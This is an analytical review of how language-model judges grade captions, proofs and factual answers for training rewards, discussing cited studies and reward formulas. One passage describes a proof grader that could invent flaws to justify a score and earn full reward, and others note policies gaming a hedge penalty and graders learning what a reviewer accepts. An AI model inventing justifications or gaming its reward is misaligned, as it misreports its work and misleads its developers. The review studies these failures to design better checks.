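A judge can find nearly as many errors with a small part of the source as with all of it. For 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues picked the three source sentences closest to each claim, which together made up 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors with these sentences alone and 92.7% with the whole source.

But false charges rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, and the result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. When they instead removed only those sentences, false charges nearly tripled. Selecting evidence also risks leaving out a needed passage, which no later step could recover in Dey and Collomosse's fact-checking system.

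Irrelevant material did modest damage. Adding 2, 5 or 10 unrelated documents to the right source cost 2 to 5 percentage points of recall.

Asking for a citation worked better than cutting the source. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for every error reduced wrongly reported errors from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer and lowered recall by only half a point. A citation also shows a person where to check the reported error. *ClaimDiff-RL* asks the judge for a reason but not for a location in the image. A prompt could require a location, such as "left of the door", but the citation result comes from a single run on text and may not hold for photographs.

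Asking the judge to restate the source before judging lowered its accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665 on summaries from another collection, HaluEval, even though the restatements were mostly faithful. So it seems better to have the judge work from the original evidence than from its own description of it. In the café example, the judge would count the chairs in the photograph rather than rely on a paragraph it had written about the photograph.

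### Checking with a smaller, specialised model

A small classifier can do the checking instead of a large language model. Kumar and colleagues built a checker from an *entailment model*, a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. Their program compares each claim in an answer with the source sentences, links the claim to any sentences that support or contradict it, and reports an error when the links form certain patterns. Each report lists the sentences it is based on.

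On 390 RAGTruth answers, this program found 92.7% of the marked errors and raised 5.6 false alarms per error-free answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the same source, found 91.5% and raised 7.5 false alarms. Much of the program's performance came from the links, since the same entailment model reached a recall of only 64% when it simply compared texts in pairs.

The program treated almost any rewording as unsupported. On 200 pairs of summaries, each with one good and one bad, it flagged 96% of the bad summaries and 92% of the good ones. Captions of the same photograph often differ in wording, and a text classifier can't process images, so this kind of checker suits outputs that stay close to a written source.

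### Right score, invented errors

A judge can also reach the right grade for the wrong reasons. Suppose a caption's only error is the number of chairs, but the judge misses it and wrongly reports an error in the awning colour. The error count is still correct, so a reward based on it would look accurate, and a test that compares only total scores would not detect the mistake.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into this problem when they trained a model to grade mathematical proofs. The grader reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It describes any flaws and then gives a score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. Mathematicians had scored the proofs used for training. The grader's reward was the product of two terms, one for following the required format and one for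 matching the expert's score:

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

Here *s′* is the grader's score and *s* is the expert's. Neither term depends on whether the flaws exist. A grader that suspected a proof was bad could give it a 0, make up a flaw to justify the score, and earn the full reward.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second grader to review the first one's reports. Experts rated a set of these reports, and the second grader learned to predict the ratings. It gives 0 if every reported flaw is invalid and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are valid, it gives 1, or 0.5 if the report has other faults, such as a score that doesn't match the flaws. The first grader's reward then became:

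$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where *R*<sub>meta</sub> is the second grader's rating. Because the terms multiply, a 0 on any of them wipes out the reward. The table applies the formula to a proof with three fatal flaws, which the expert scored 0. It assumes that the format is correct and that the second grader makes no mistakes.

| The first grader's report | Its score | *R*<sub>score</sub> | *R*<sub>meta</sub> | Old reward | New reward |
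|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three real flaws | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One invented flaw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One real flaw and one invented | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No flaws | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One of the three real flaws | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The fourth row shows a deliberate gap in the second grader, which is instructed to accept a report that finds no flaws even if the proof has obvious ones. Only the expert's score can reveal that mistake, and here it does. But neither check reveals that the report in the last row is incomplete. The formula discourages false charges, but it discourages missed errors only when they change the overall score. That may be enough for grading a proof, where one fatal flaw determines the grade. It would work less well for captions, where each missed error changes the count.

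On held-out proofs, the average quality of the first grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the second grader measured that quality, and the first grader had been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the gain could come from learning what the second grader accepts. Blind ratings by mathematicians of reports from before and after the change would have been stronger evidence.

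The same pair of steps later replaced human labelling. For each new proof, the first grader wrote several independent reports, and the second grader reviewed each report of a flaw several times. A report counted as valid if most of its reviews upheld it. If enough of the reports with the lowest score were valid, the proof received that score. If no report of a flaw was valid, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process supplied all the labels. Shao and colleagues write that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments when checked, but they give no figure.

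This arrangement collects several reports to find more errors, then reviews them to remove invented ones. If each report has an independent 50% chance of mentioning a particular flaw, four reports have a 94% chance of mentioning it at least once. More reports also bring in more invented flaws, which is why the review matters. Shao and colleagues argue that reviewing a reported flaw is easier than finding one. Difference-based grading could do the same by merging several lists of differences and then checking each entry, though this would take several times as much computation.

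### Ruling against evidence the judge has listed

Even a judge that finds the relevant evidence may not use it. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested this with AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims with evidence that people collected. AVeriTeC has four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting. *ClaimDiff-RL* groups the last two together as "ambiguous". More evidence could settle a claim that has too little of it. But if the judge already has good evidence on both sides and fails to report the conflict, searching for more doesn't address that failure.

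One of the claims is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but qualifies it for patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for a long time. The dataset's label is "conflicting", but a panel of three older judges judged the claim refuted, with an average confidence of 0.96.

Xu then gave four newer judges the 150 claims labelled "conflicting", together with all the evidence. The judges picked a side on 21% to 48% of these claims, even though the prompt described the "conflicting" label at length, gave three examples of it, and told the judges not to reduce such cases to "refuted".

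In a second version, each judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim, without seeing the possible verdicts. Then, in a new conversation, it received the claim, the evidence and its own list, and gave a verdict.

| Judge | Picked a side, one step | Picked a side after listing | Of those, had listed opposing evidence | Called one-sided evidence "conflicting", before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
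| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 18.0% | 18 of 27 (67%) | 9.0%, 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.2% | 22.1% | 23 of 33 (70%) | 5.1%, 8.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.3% | 38.9% | 27 of 58 (47%) | 4.0%, 4.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.6% | 25.0% | 13 of 37 (35%) | 18.0%, 13.0% |

The fourth column covers cases where the judge listed evidence for the other side and then ruled against it. The median number of opposing items was two for every judge, so these usually weren't stray mentions. A list of evidence therefore shows what the judge found but doesn't establish what decided the verdict.

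Ruling against some of the evidence isn't always a mistake, because one strong source can outweigh two weak ones. These rulings are judged against AVeriTeC's labels, which are unreliable. Xu had two people review 20 of the claims before a larger audit that never took place. One reviewer would have kept the "conflicting" label on three claims and the other on two, but they didn't agree on any of the claims that should keep it. The rates therefore measure disagreement with AVeriTeC, and some of the disagreements may be defensible.

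A separate test gives more reason to think that the judges overlooked conflicts they could recognise. In a new conversation, Xu asked each judge only whether the evidence contained both substantial support and substantial refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. On claims where they had correctly picked a side, they answered yes only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time. The other two judges failed a check on the test itself, so their answers are weak evidence. As Xu notes, a judge that can recognise a conflict when asked about it may not have considered it when giving the original verdict.

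High confidence doesn't identify the correct verdicts either. The older panel's average confidence was 0.933 when it was right to pick a side and 0.902 when it was wrong to. A cutoff high enough to remove most of the wrong verdicts would also remove many correct ones.

### How wording changes the verdict

The detailed instructions in Xu's prompt made a large difference. When Xu replaced them with a short description of each label, the four judges picked a side on 59% to 64% of the conflicting claims. So if *ClaimDiff-RL* added "unclear" to its list of verdicts, its prompt would probably also have to explain when to use it.

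The question put to the judge also affects how often it objects wrongly. In one test by Kumar and colleagues, the judge evaluated responses to instructions with requirements that a program could check, such as a word limit or a required format. The judge wrongly objected to 55% of the requirements that the response had met when the prompt asked whether the response was good, and to 41% when the prompt asked whether it met every requirement.

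Extra context can also hurt. Without the source, a judge flagged 54% of the correct answers in HaluEval when given both the question and the answer, but only 20% when given the answer alone. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to produce its own answer and flag any that differed. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the question may not explain the whole gap.

Verdicts can vary even when the prompt stays the same. Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services with the same prompt and claims, using settings meant to minimise randomness. The verdicts matched on 217 of 279 claims (78%). Switching services during training could therefore change the reward even if the judge stays the same.

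### One reply or two

In *ClaimDiff-RL*, the judge lists the differences and gives the verdicts in a single reply. This saves computation, and the judge has both captions and the photograph in view throughout. But one step may influence the other. After listing "chair count" as a difference, the judge may be more likely to report an error there. It may also leave out differences that would be hard to settle.

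The order of the fields could add to this. The reply gives the verdict before the reason, so the reason may only justify a decision that the judge has already made. Xu's prompt had the opposite order, and the judge decided while reasoning. By the time gpt-oss-120b reached the verdict, it assigned a probability of at least 0.99998 to the word it was about to write. The judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* can reason before it starts its reply, which may make the order of the fields less important.

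Of these studies, Xu's experiment comes closest to testing separate steps, and its results are mixed. Listing the evidence first made three of the four judges pick a side less often. gpt-oss-120b clearly improved, making 14 fewer wrong rulings with no increase in false "conflicting" labels. GPT-5.6 Terra made 17 fewer wrong rulings but wrongly called 11 more one-sided cases "conflicting", so most of its gain came from using that label more often. Mistral Small 4 showed no clear change.

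The two versions differed only in whether the judge could see its own list when it gave the verdict. Xu didn't test having the judge write the list and the verdict in one reply, so the experiment doesn't show whether separate calls work better than a single call. Separate calls are not reliably better. In the clinical-notes study by Fox and colleagues, a single prompt that listed facts and then checked them flagged more omissions than a pipeline with separate calls, although it also flagged more notes that had no omissions.

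A cleaner test would keep the list of differences the same and vary only where the checking happens. The same judge would give its verdicts once in the original reply and once in a new conversation, and people would check both sets against the photographs. A third version could replace the two claims with a neutral question, such as "How many chairs are there?", so that neither caption suggests an answer. Neither *ClaimDiff-RL* nor the studies by Kumar, Shao, Xu and their colleagues include this comparison.

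The number of extra judge calls is a good reason to run that test before changing the design. With 10,000 training images and 8 captions for each, one pass takes 80,000 judge calls. Checking all of a caption's differences in one additional call would double that to 160,000. If a caption has five differences on average and each gets its own call, the total rises to 480,000.

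## The reference as a comparison aid or as an answer key

When the photograph and the reference disagree, the judge needs instructions on which one to follow. If the reference is a *comparison aid*, the judge uses it only to find points to check against the photograph. A judge that treats the reference as an *answer key* counts any departure from it as an error, even one the photograph supports.

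The same caption can get opposite grades depending on whether the judge uses the reference as a comparison aid or as an answer key. Suppose the reference for the café photograph wrongly describes a green awning and a cat in the window, while the candidate caption correctly mentions a red awning and a bicycle.

| Candidate | Reference | Photograph | With a comparison aid | With an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
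| red awning | green awning | red awning | reference is wrong | candidate is wrong |
| a bicycle | nothing | a bicycle | no error | unsupported addition |
| nothing | a cat in the window | no cat | reference is wrong | candidate omitted the cat |
| on a street corner | on a street corner | mid-block | no difference listed | no difference listed |

In the first three rows, a grader that uses the reference as an answer key penalises a correct caption. Some graders with answer keys ignore additions, so they accept the bicycle, but they also accept invented details. In the last row, both captions make the same mistake, and neither way of using the reference reveals it.

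### What the prompts ask for

*ClaimDiff-RL* uses the reference as a comparison aid in its reward prompt, which begins, "You are comparing two image captions based strictly on the image." The prompt labels the captions A and B without identifying the reference, so the judge can't defer to a caption because it is labeled as the reference. The paper compares this with a method in which the judge sees a reference but returns one score. The prompt for that method identifies the reference and includes the warning that it "may be incomplete or contain mistakes."

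*Libra* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a very different prompt to grade solutions to mathematical problems. The judge receives no reference. The prompt instructs it to start by "generating your own answer to the prompt" and then to compare the response with that answer. The judge's answer becomes the answer key, and the prompt has no instruction to recheck it when the response differs.

### When an answer key is right

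An answer key works well when a question has one acceptable answer, someone has checked that answer, and a match is easy to recognise. Zhou and colleagues used such keys to build their benchmark. For problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are all whole numbers, a program compared each response's final answer with the official one, so no judgement was needed. For problems whose answers include fractions and formulas, which can be written in several ways, they also used a model and human annotators.

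This kind of key covers only the final answer. A response can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, so Shao and colleagues needed a grader that reads the whole proof.

A judge can also benefit from an answer key when it grades short factual answers. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of correct and invented answers from HaluEval. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 when it had only the question and the answer being graded, 0.852 when it also had supporting knowledge, and 0.919 when it had the correct answer instead of that knowledge. Giving it the correct answer as well as the knowledge raised the score by 0.051 over the knowledge alone.

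Part of that advantage arises because a correct answer under review largely repeats the reference. The researchers consider recall, the share of invented answers the judge caught, a fairer comparison. Recall was 88.2% when the judge was given the correct answer and 85.0% when it was given the knowledge, so the correct answer still helped slightly more.

### When the key is incomplete

Even for short factual questions, reference lists often omit right answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, describe a question that asks where a river begins and ends, but whose reference names only the end. They audited the references for 52 questions, found that 11 had partly wrong lists, and couldn't resolve 3.

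Judges that grade by such lists err mostly by rejecting right answers. One judge compared each of 624 answers with the references and passed or failed it. It accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 right ones, mostly where the references were incomplete. A match with a reference was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong.

Feng and colleagues then looked at 26 answers that a dataset's reference-based labels marked wrong but that their own annotators found factually correct. An ideal judge would therefore give them a mean score of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Judges that saw only the references gave mean scores of 0.291 to 0.339, while judges that saw facts retrieved from other sources gave 0.645 to 0.780. These figures are average scores, not the share of answers judged correctly. They also don't show how judges perform on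 answers in general, because these answers were chosen for being cases where the references had failed.

A warning in the prompt doesn't reliably prevent these errors. One reference-only judge had the instruction "Do not treat absence from evidence as false", with "evidence" meaning the reference list, and could decline to give a score. It still deducted an average of 0.161 from correct answers in a later set. The warning may have helped somewhat, but a judge with only an incomplete list cannot check whether an unlisted answer is true.

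The researchers' own grader, FactForm, uses the reference as both a comparison aid and an answer key. If an answer matches a reference, FactForm accepts it unless the answer also contains a serious factual error. If it doesn't match, the judge checks it against a short note based on Wikipedia. The system writes this note from the question alone, so the answer can't influence which facts it looks up. If the note doesn't cover the point, the judge relies on its own background knowledge or gives partial credit.

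Feng and colleagues tested FactForm on 998 new answers, and people checked 400 of them for factual correctness. They measured *balanced error*, which is the average of the mean score given to wrong answers and the mean amount taken off right ones. FactForm had a balanced error of 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best reference-only judge.

The improvement came from answers marked wrong against the references, about 30% of which were actually correct. On this whole group, FactForm had a balanced error of 0.156, compared with 0.316 to 0.346 for the reference-only judges. On answers labeled correct in the dataset, the best reference-only judge had a lower error than FactForm (0.192 against 0.244). FactForm also costs about four times as much per answer as a reference-only judge, so the extra step is worthwhile mainly when the references are incomplete.

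One-sided errors can also reverse a comparison between two systems. Feng and colleagues compared a model's stated confidence in its answers with versions adjusted to fit exact-match labels. Exact matching rejected 42% of the correct answers, so the adjusted confidence values were too low. Under the same labels, they scored better than the raw confidence by 0.239 on the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness. Under human labels for the same 141 answers, they scored worse by 0.103. On a second set of questions, the difference under human labels was 0.017, which could be chance.

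### A correct reference can still mislead

A reference can cause errors even when everything in it is true. The clearest evidence comes from Kumar and colleagues' FRANK tests, where seeing the article stopped the judge from flagging many correct sentences. FRANK also has a human-written reference summary for each article, and adding it undid most of that improvement:

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Correct sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
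|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

About half the sentences contained errors, so flagging every sentence would give a precision of 0.506. Giving the judge the article raised precision by 0.195, from 0.544 to 0.739. Adding the reference summary lowered it by 0.160, which undid 82% of that gain. For balanced accuracy, the summary undid a smaller share of the gain, 74%, because the judge with both texts also found more of the real errors (93% instead of 84%). Two more runs of the conditions with a reference gave nearly the same results.

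A reference helped with HaluEval's questions and hurt here because the two tasks differ. If a question has one correct answer, an answer that differs from it is wrong. But an article has many good summaries, and each leaves out things that another includes. A judge that compares a summary with the reference will therefore flag sentences that are faithful to the article but have no counterpart in the reference.

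Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge flagged such sentences, even though it could also read the article, because comparing two short texts is easier than finding the relevant passage in a long one. They present this as an interpretation of their measurements, which show that the judge given both texts behaved more like the judge given only the reference than like the judge given only the article.

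Captions resemble summaries in this respect, and the judge in *ClaimDiff-RL* also receives the evidence and a reference together. This judge reported more hallucinations when it had a human reference. On FRANK, adding the reference increased both the real errors found and the false positives, so the extra hallucinations could be a similar mixture.

The reference may do less harm in *ClaimDiff-RL*, because the evaluation prompt states that correct details missing from the human caption are not hallucinations and requires a check of each addition against the image. A photograph may also be quicker to consult than a long article. The FRANK result comes from one judge and one dataset. The prompts for its four conditions differed only in the material supplied, so it doesn't show whether instructions like those in *ClaimDiff-RL* would have prevented the harm. To find out, researchers could have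 people check the hallucinations that the judge reports only when it has the reference.

### When the judge overrules the reference

Judges can also make the opposite error and reject an answer that matches the key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges on up to 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. They replaced the correct reference for every question with a wrong one. In *random swaps*, the replacement was another answer of the same type from the dataset, such as a different person's name. In *plausible swaps*, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer. The researchers kept only swaps that conflicted with what the judges believed.

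They also wrote two candidate answers to each question, one that matched the original reference and one that matched the swapped reference. The judge graded both answers against both references, which gave four verdicts per question. It was supposed to accept an answer if and only if it matched the reference in the prompt.

One question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference answer is Shere Khan, and a random swap changed it to Bing Russell. When the candidate answered "Bing Russell", the judge reasoned that the reference was wrong and marked the answer incorrect.

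Random swaps reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by 27 to 49 percentage points, depending on the dataset. GPT-5, the newest of the judges, lost only 0.4 to 2.8 points. Plausible swaps lowered accuracy less, by 8 to 22 points for GPT-4o and at most 1.3 for GPT-5. Larger models from the same family weren't consistently more faithful to the reference.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the judges rely on their own knowledge and disregard the reference. Their detailed results suggest that different judges did different things. The table gives the share of answers that four of them accepted after random swaps on SciQ, a set of science questions:

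| Judge | Answer matching the swapped reference | Answer that is actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| Following the reference perfectly | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 8.2% |
| Qwen-3-4B with reasoning | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.0% | 14.5% |

Of the four, Qwen-2.5-72B came closest to replacing the reference with its own knowledge. GPT-4o usually rejected both answers, as if an answer had to match the reference and also be true. The small Qwen model usually accepted both, as if either were enough. In training, on questions with a wrong reference, a judge like GPT-4o would give every answer a low reward, while one like the small Qwen model would reward right and wrong answers alike.

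Instructions helped only partly. Telling GPT-4o to base its verdict solely on the reference reduced its loss on the NQ-Open dataset from 37.3 to 22.5 points. Asking it to reason step by step first increased the loss for random swaps on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2 points, but reduced the loss for plausible swaps on all four datasets. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and all 50 contained an explicit appeal to the judge's own knowledge.

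### When overruling it is a fault

Lee and colleagues argue that a judge should follow the reference even when it would have answered differently, because that is its assigned job. This is clearly right when the reference has authority that the judge lacks. For example, the holder of a record may have changed since the judge was trained, a company may define its own refund policy, or a test may deliberately ask about an imaginary world. A judge that overrules the reference in these cases is not doing the grading task its developer set.

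The argument is weaker when the key is supposed to be true but is wrong. Rejecting "Bing Russell" gives the more accurate grade, but if the judge does so silently, the developer doesn't learn that the key contains an error, and two judges with different knowledge will grade against different answers. It would be more useful for the judge to grade against the reference and report the conflict separately, so that a person can correct the key.

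The judges' resistance also varied with the kind of fact. On FreshQA, a dataset that labels questions by how quickly their answers change, swapped references caused small losses for fast-changing facts and larger losses for stable ones. A developer would want roughly this pattern, because a reference that contradicts the judge about this month's record holder may well be newer than the judge's knowledge, whereas one that contradicts it about basic science is probably wrong. However, a judge can also be confidently wrong about stable facts.

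Current judges are probably closer to GPT-5 than to GPT-4o, so the opposite danger, trusting a wrong reference, is more important. A judge that accepts 98.8% of the answers that match a wrong key will carry a dataset's mistakes into the grades. As judges follow instructions more faithfully, the role the prompt gives the reference matters more.

In difference-based grading, a judge is at fault if it relies on either the reference or its own prior belief. Even if the reference has a green awning and the judge expects café awnings to be green, it should check the photograph to decide. Lee and colleagues' judges had no evidence to consult, so the study doesn't measure how often a judge with evidence would decide correctly.

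### The judge's own answer as the key

Lee and colleagues also tested swapped references that agreed with the judge. They asked each judge the questions, kept those on which its answer differed from the dataset's reference, and used the judge's answer as the new reference. For GPT-4o, this left 327 of the 1,000 NQ-Open questions. With these references, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. The judges applied their own answers about as reliably as they applied the original references, even though the dataset counted those answers as wrong.

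Some of those answers were probably right, given the gaps that Feng and colleagues found in reference lists. But when an answer used as the key is wrong, the judge accepts responses that repeat the mistake and rejects correct ones, and its verdicts look the same as they would with a correct key.

The *Libra* prompt creates this situation on purpose, and on balance it helps. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 3,740 responses, half of them correct, to 204 hard mathematical problems. With an earlier prompt that rated the response directly, Qwen3-32B classified 56.1% of the incorrect responses correctly. When it had to answer the problem first, this rose to 68.0%, and its accuracy on correct responses rose slightly, from 87.5% to 88.2%. Seven of the nine models that the researchers hadn't trained themselves scored higher with the *Libra* prompt. The two prompts also differ in other ways, so writing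 an answer first may not account for the whole gain.

Even with the better prompt, Qwen3-32B falsely accepted 32.0% of the incorrect responses and falsely rejected 11.8% of the correct ones. Wrong keys alone should produce more false rejections than false acceptances, unless the judge and the responses tend to make the same mistakes. A judge that solves a problem incorrectly should reject every correct response to it, but accept an incorrect response only if it contains the same wrong answer.

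One possible reason is shared mistakes, since Qwen3-32B also wrote about a fifth of the responses. Another is that the prompt contains the response, so the judge can read it before writing its own answer and may be influenced by it. Having the judge solve the problem in a separate call, before it sees the response, would remove that influence. FactForm's note already works this way.

*ClaimDiff-RL* has a related problem because the same Gemini model writes the training references and judges the captions. If Gemini mistook a coat stand for a fourth chair when it wrote the reference, it may confirm the mistake when it checks the photograph as the judge. The reference would then work as an answer key, even though the prompt never describes it as one.

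*ClaimDiff-RL* counts the errors that its judge finds in the references, so the judge doesn't simply endorse them, but this count doesn't show how many errors the judge misses. To measure that, researchers could adapt Lee and colleagues' method by planting false details in the reference captions, some believable and some absurd, and counting how often the judge relies on the photograph over the caption. If they did this with references from Gemini and from another model, they could also see whether the judge is more lenient toward its own writing.

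### Missing facts and the human caption

*ClaimDiff-RL* says that its evaluation doesn't treat the human caption as exhaustive ground truth. This is true for contradictions and extra information, which the judge checks against the photograph.

But the judge doesn't check missing facts against the photograph, so the human caption is the answer key for anything the candidate leaves out. The prompt labels this caption the "Ground Truth Caption", and the judge writes "missing" where it would otherwise record its check.

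Suppose the human writer imagined the cat in the café window. Four candidates could describe the same window as follows:

| Candidate | Result in the evaluation | Errors counted |
|---|---|---|
| "The window is empty" | contradiction, which the photograph supports | none |
| "A cat sits in the window" | no difference from the human caption | none |
| "A dog sits in the window" | contradiction, which the photograph refutes | one hallucination |
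| Nothing about the window | missing fact | one missing fact |

If the reference's writer mistakenly mentions a cat, a caption that repeats the mistake gets a better result than one that doesn't mention a cat. An accurate caption avoids the penalty only if it says there is no cat, which few captions would do.

Human writers make such mistakes too, as Fox and colleagues found when they audited clinicians' notes. The captions are probably much better, because describing a photograph is easier than documenting a consultation, but *ClaimDiff-RL* gives no error rate for them.

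A rough calculation shows how errors in the human captions could inflate the count of missing facts. One of the trained models averaged 0.80 missing facts per caption, or 128 over the 160 images. If one human caption in ten contained a single false detail and the model mentioned none of these details, 16 of the 128 omissions, or one in eight, would be spurious.

Errors in the human captions would affect comparisons between models less than they would the totals. Every model is judged against the same 160 captions, so a false detail that no model repeats adds one missing fact to each model's count and cancels out. The problem would be greater if one model tended to make the same mistakes as the human writers. The errors would also distort any comparison of hallucinations with omissions, because only the omission count includes them.

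The experts in the paper's human audit saw both the photograph and the human caption, so they could have caught some of these cases. But the paper reports one accuracy figure for hallucinations and missing facts together. A separate figure for missing facts would help only if the experts checked whether the omitted detail was in the photograph, not just whether the candidate had left it out.

The reward prompt handles omissions better because it has the judge decide, for every difference, which caption the photograph supports. So, at least as written, *ClaimDiff-RL* treats omissions more carefully in training than in evaluation.

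The researchers could fix the evaluation by also asking the judge whether each missing fact is visible in the photograph. The judge would answer yes, no or unclear, and only "yes" would count as an omission. "No" would count as an error in the human caption, which would give the researchers a list of captions to correct. The judge already has the photograph, so this would add a few words to its reply and require no further calls.

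## Turning the verdicts into a score

After the judge lists the differences, a short program turns the list into one number. *ClaimDiff-RL* tests two formulas. The *candidate-only reward*, which the paper calls "actor-only", counts the candidate's errors. The *relative reward* subtracts the reference's error count from the candidate's. Both formulas use only the number of differences and the severity of each recorded error.

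### The two formulas

Each error has a weight *w*. By default, *w* is 1 for a minor error, 1.25 for a medium one and 1.6 for a major one. The program adds up the weights of the candidate's errors to get *E*<sub>cand</sub>, and does the same for the reference to get *E*<sub>ref</sub>. *D* is the number of differences, and *W*<sub>max</sub> is the largest weight, here 1.6. Each caption can have only one recorded error per difference, so the highest possible total is *W*<sub>max</sub> × *D*. The rewards are:

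$$R_{\text{cand}} = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{cand}}}{W_{\max} D}$$

$$R_{\text{rel}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\,\text{clamp}\!\left(\frac{E_{\text{cand}} - E_{\text{ref}}}{W_{\max} D},\, -1,\, 1\right)$$

The clamp keeps the fraction between −1 and 1, though it should never be needed when each caption has at most one error per difference. The candidate-only reward is 1 for a caption with no errors and 0 for one with a major error in every difference. The relative reward is above 0.5 when the candidate's weighted errors are lower than the reference's.

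Suppose the judge lists four differences for the café photograph:

| Candidate | Reference | Candidate's error | Reference's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| four chairs | three chairs (correct) | major, 1.6 | none |
| red awning (correct) | green awning | none | major, 1.6 |
| nothing | a chalkboard menu (correct) | medium, 1.25 | none |
| a waiter (correct) | a man in an apron (correct) | none | none |
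| **Total** | | **2.85** | **1.6** |

The highest possible total is 1.6 × 4 = 6.4. The candidate-only reward is therefore 1 − 2.85/6.4 ≈ 0.55, and the relative reward is 0.5 − 0.5 × (2.85 − 1.6)/6.4 ≈ 0.40.

Dividing by the largest weight means that a major error always lowers the candidate-only reward by 1/*D*, whatever the weights are. With the default weights, a medium error lowers it by 0.78/*D* and a minor one by 0.63/*D*. With the stronger weights that the paper also tests (1, 1.5 and 2), those penalties fall to 0.75/*D* and 0.5/*D*. Stronger weights therefore reduce the penalty for omissions without changing the penalty for false statements, which fits the paper's finding that they led to more missing facts. The default weights are also close together, so two lapses of tone add up to a larger penalty than one invented object (2 against 1.6).

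The judge compares each caption with the reference separately, so *D* and *E*<sub>ref</sub> can vary among the eight captions of a photograph. This variation is why the relative reward and the candidate-only reward train the model differently. If both quantities were the same for all eight captions, the relative reward would equal the candidate-only reward halved and shifted by a constant, and standard GRPO would compute the same advantages from either.

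### No differences, and too many hedges

The candidate-only formula would divide by zero if the judge found no differences. Giving such captions a reward of 1 would overrate short or noncommittal ones, so the program gives them a fixed neutral reward. *ClaimDiff-RL* doesn't state the value of this reward. A natural choice is 0.5, which the relative formula produces when neither caption has an error. But under the candidate-only reward, a caption that agreed with a perfect reference on every point would then score 0.5, less than the flawed café caption's 0.55. This may rarely happen, since the prompt asks the judge for at least one difference.

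The program also lowers the reward of captions that hedge too often. It searches the caption for phrases such as "possibly", "looks like", "roughly" and "red or orange", and allows one per 90 words. It then multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on the excess:

$$R_{\text{final}} = R \times e^{-0.1 \times \text{excess hedges}}$$

A 200-word caption can contain two hedges without penalty. If it contains five, the three extra hedges multiply the reward by about 0.74, which would lower a reward of 0.55 to 0.41. The researchers did not tune the value 0.1, but removing the penalty roughly doubled the rate of hedging.

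The phrase search doesn't use the photograph, so it counts "possibly four chairs" even if a shape behind the table really could be a chair. If the photograph is clear, the caption can lose reward twice, because the judge also records the hedge as an error. When the judge accepts the hedge, the penalty may still be too weak to stop hedging. In the café example, one excess hedge lowers the reward by about 0.05 and a major error lowers it by 0.25, so a policy would do better to hedge whenever its guess had more than about a one in five chance of being wrong.

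### How a single mistake moves the score

The next table changes one thing at a time in the café example. These figures are illustrative calculations, not measurements.

| Change | Candidate-only | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| The judge wrongly records "a waiter" as a major error | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| The judge misreads the awning as green and faults the candidate instead of the reference | 0.30 | 0.15 |
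| The judge lists the missing menu but records no error | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| The judge never lists the missing menu | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| The judge records "a man in an apron" as a major error | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| The candidate corrects the chair count | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| The list has four more differences, with no errors | 0.78 | 0.45 |

If the judge wrongly counts one major error against the candidate in a list of *D* differences, the candidate-only reward falls by 1/*D* and the relative reward by 1/(2*D*), so the mistake has a larger effect when the list is short. The relative reward is more robust only if the mistake affects one caption. When the judge misreads the awning, it adds an error to the candidate and removes one from the reference, so the relative reward also falls by 1/*D*.

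The relative reward also depends on the errors the judge reports in the reference, which the policy didn't write. When the judge reports a major error there, real or not, the reward for the same candidate rises from 0.40 to 0.53. If the judge reported the same reference errors in all eight comparisons, and *D* was also the same, the effect would cancel within the group. If it reports an error in only some comparisons, the captions in those comparisons gain an advantage unrelated to their quality.

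### Raising the score without correcting anything

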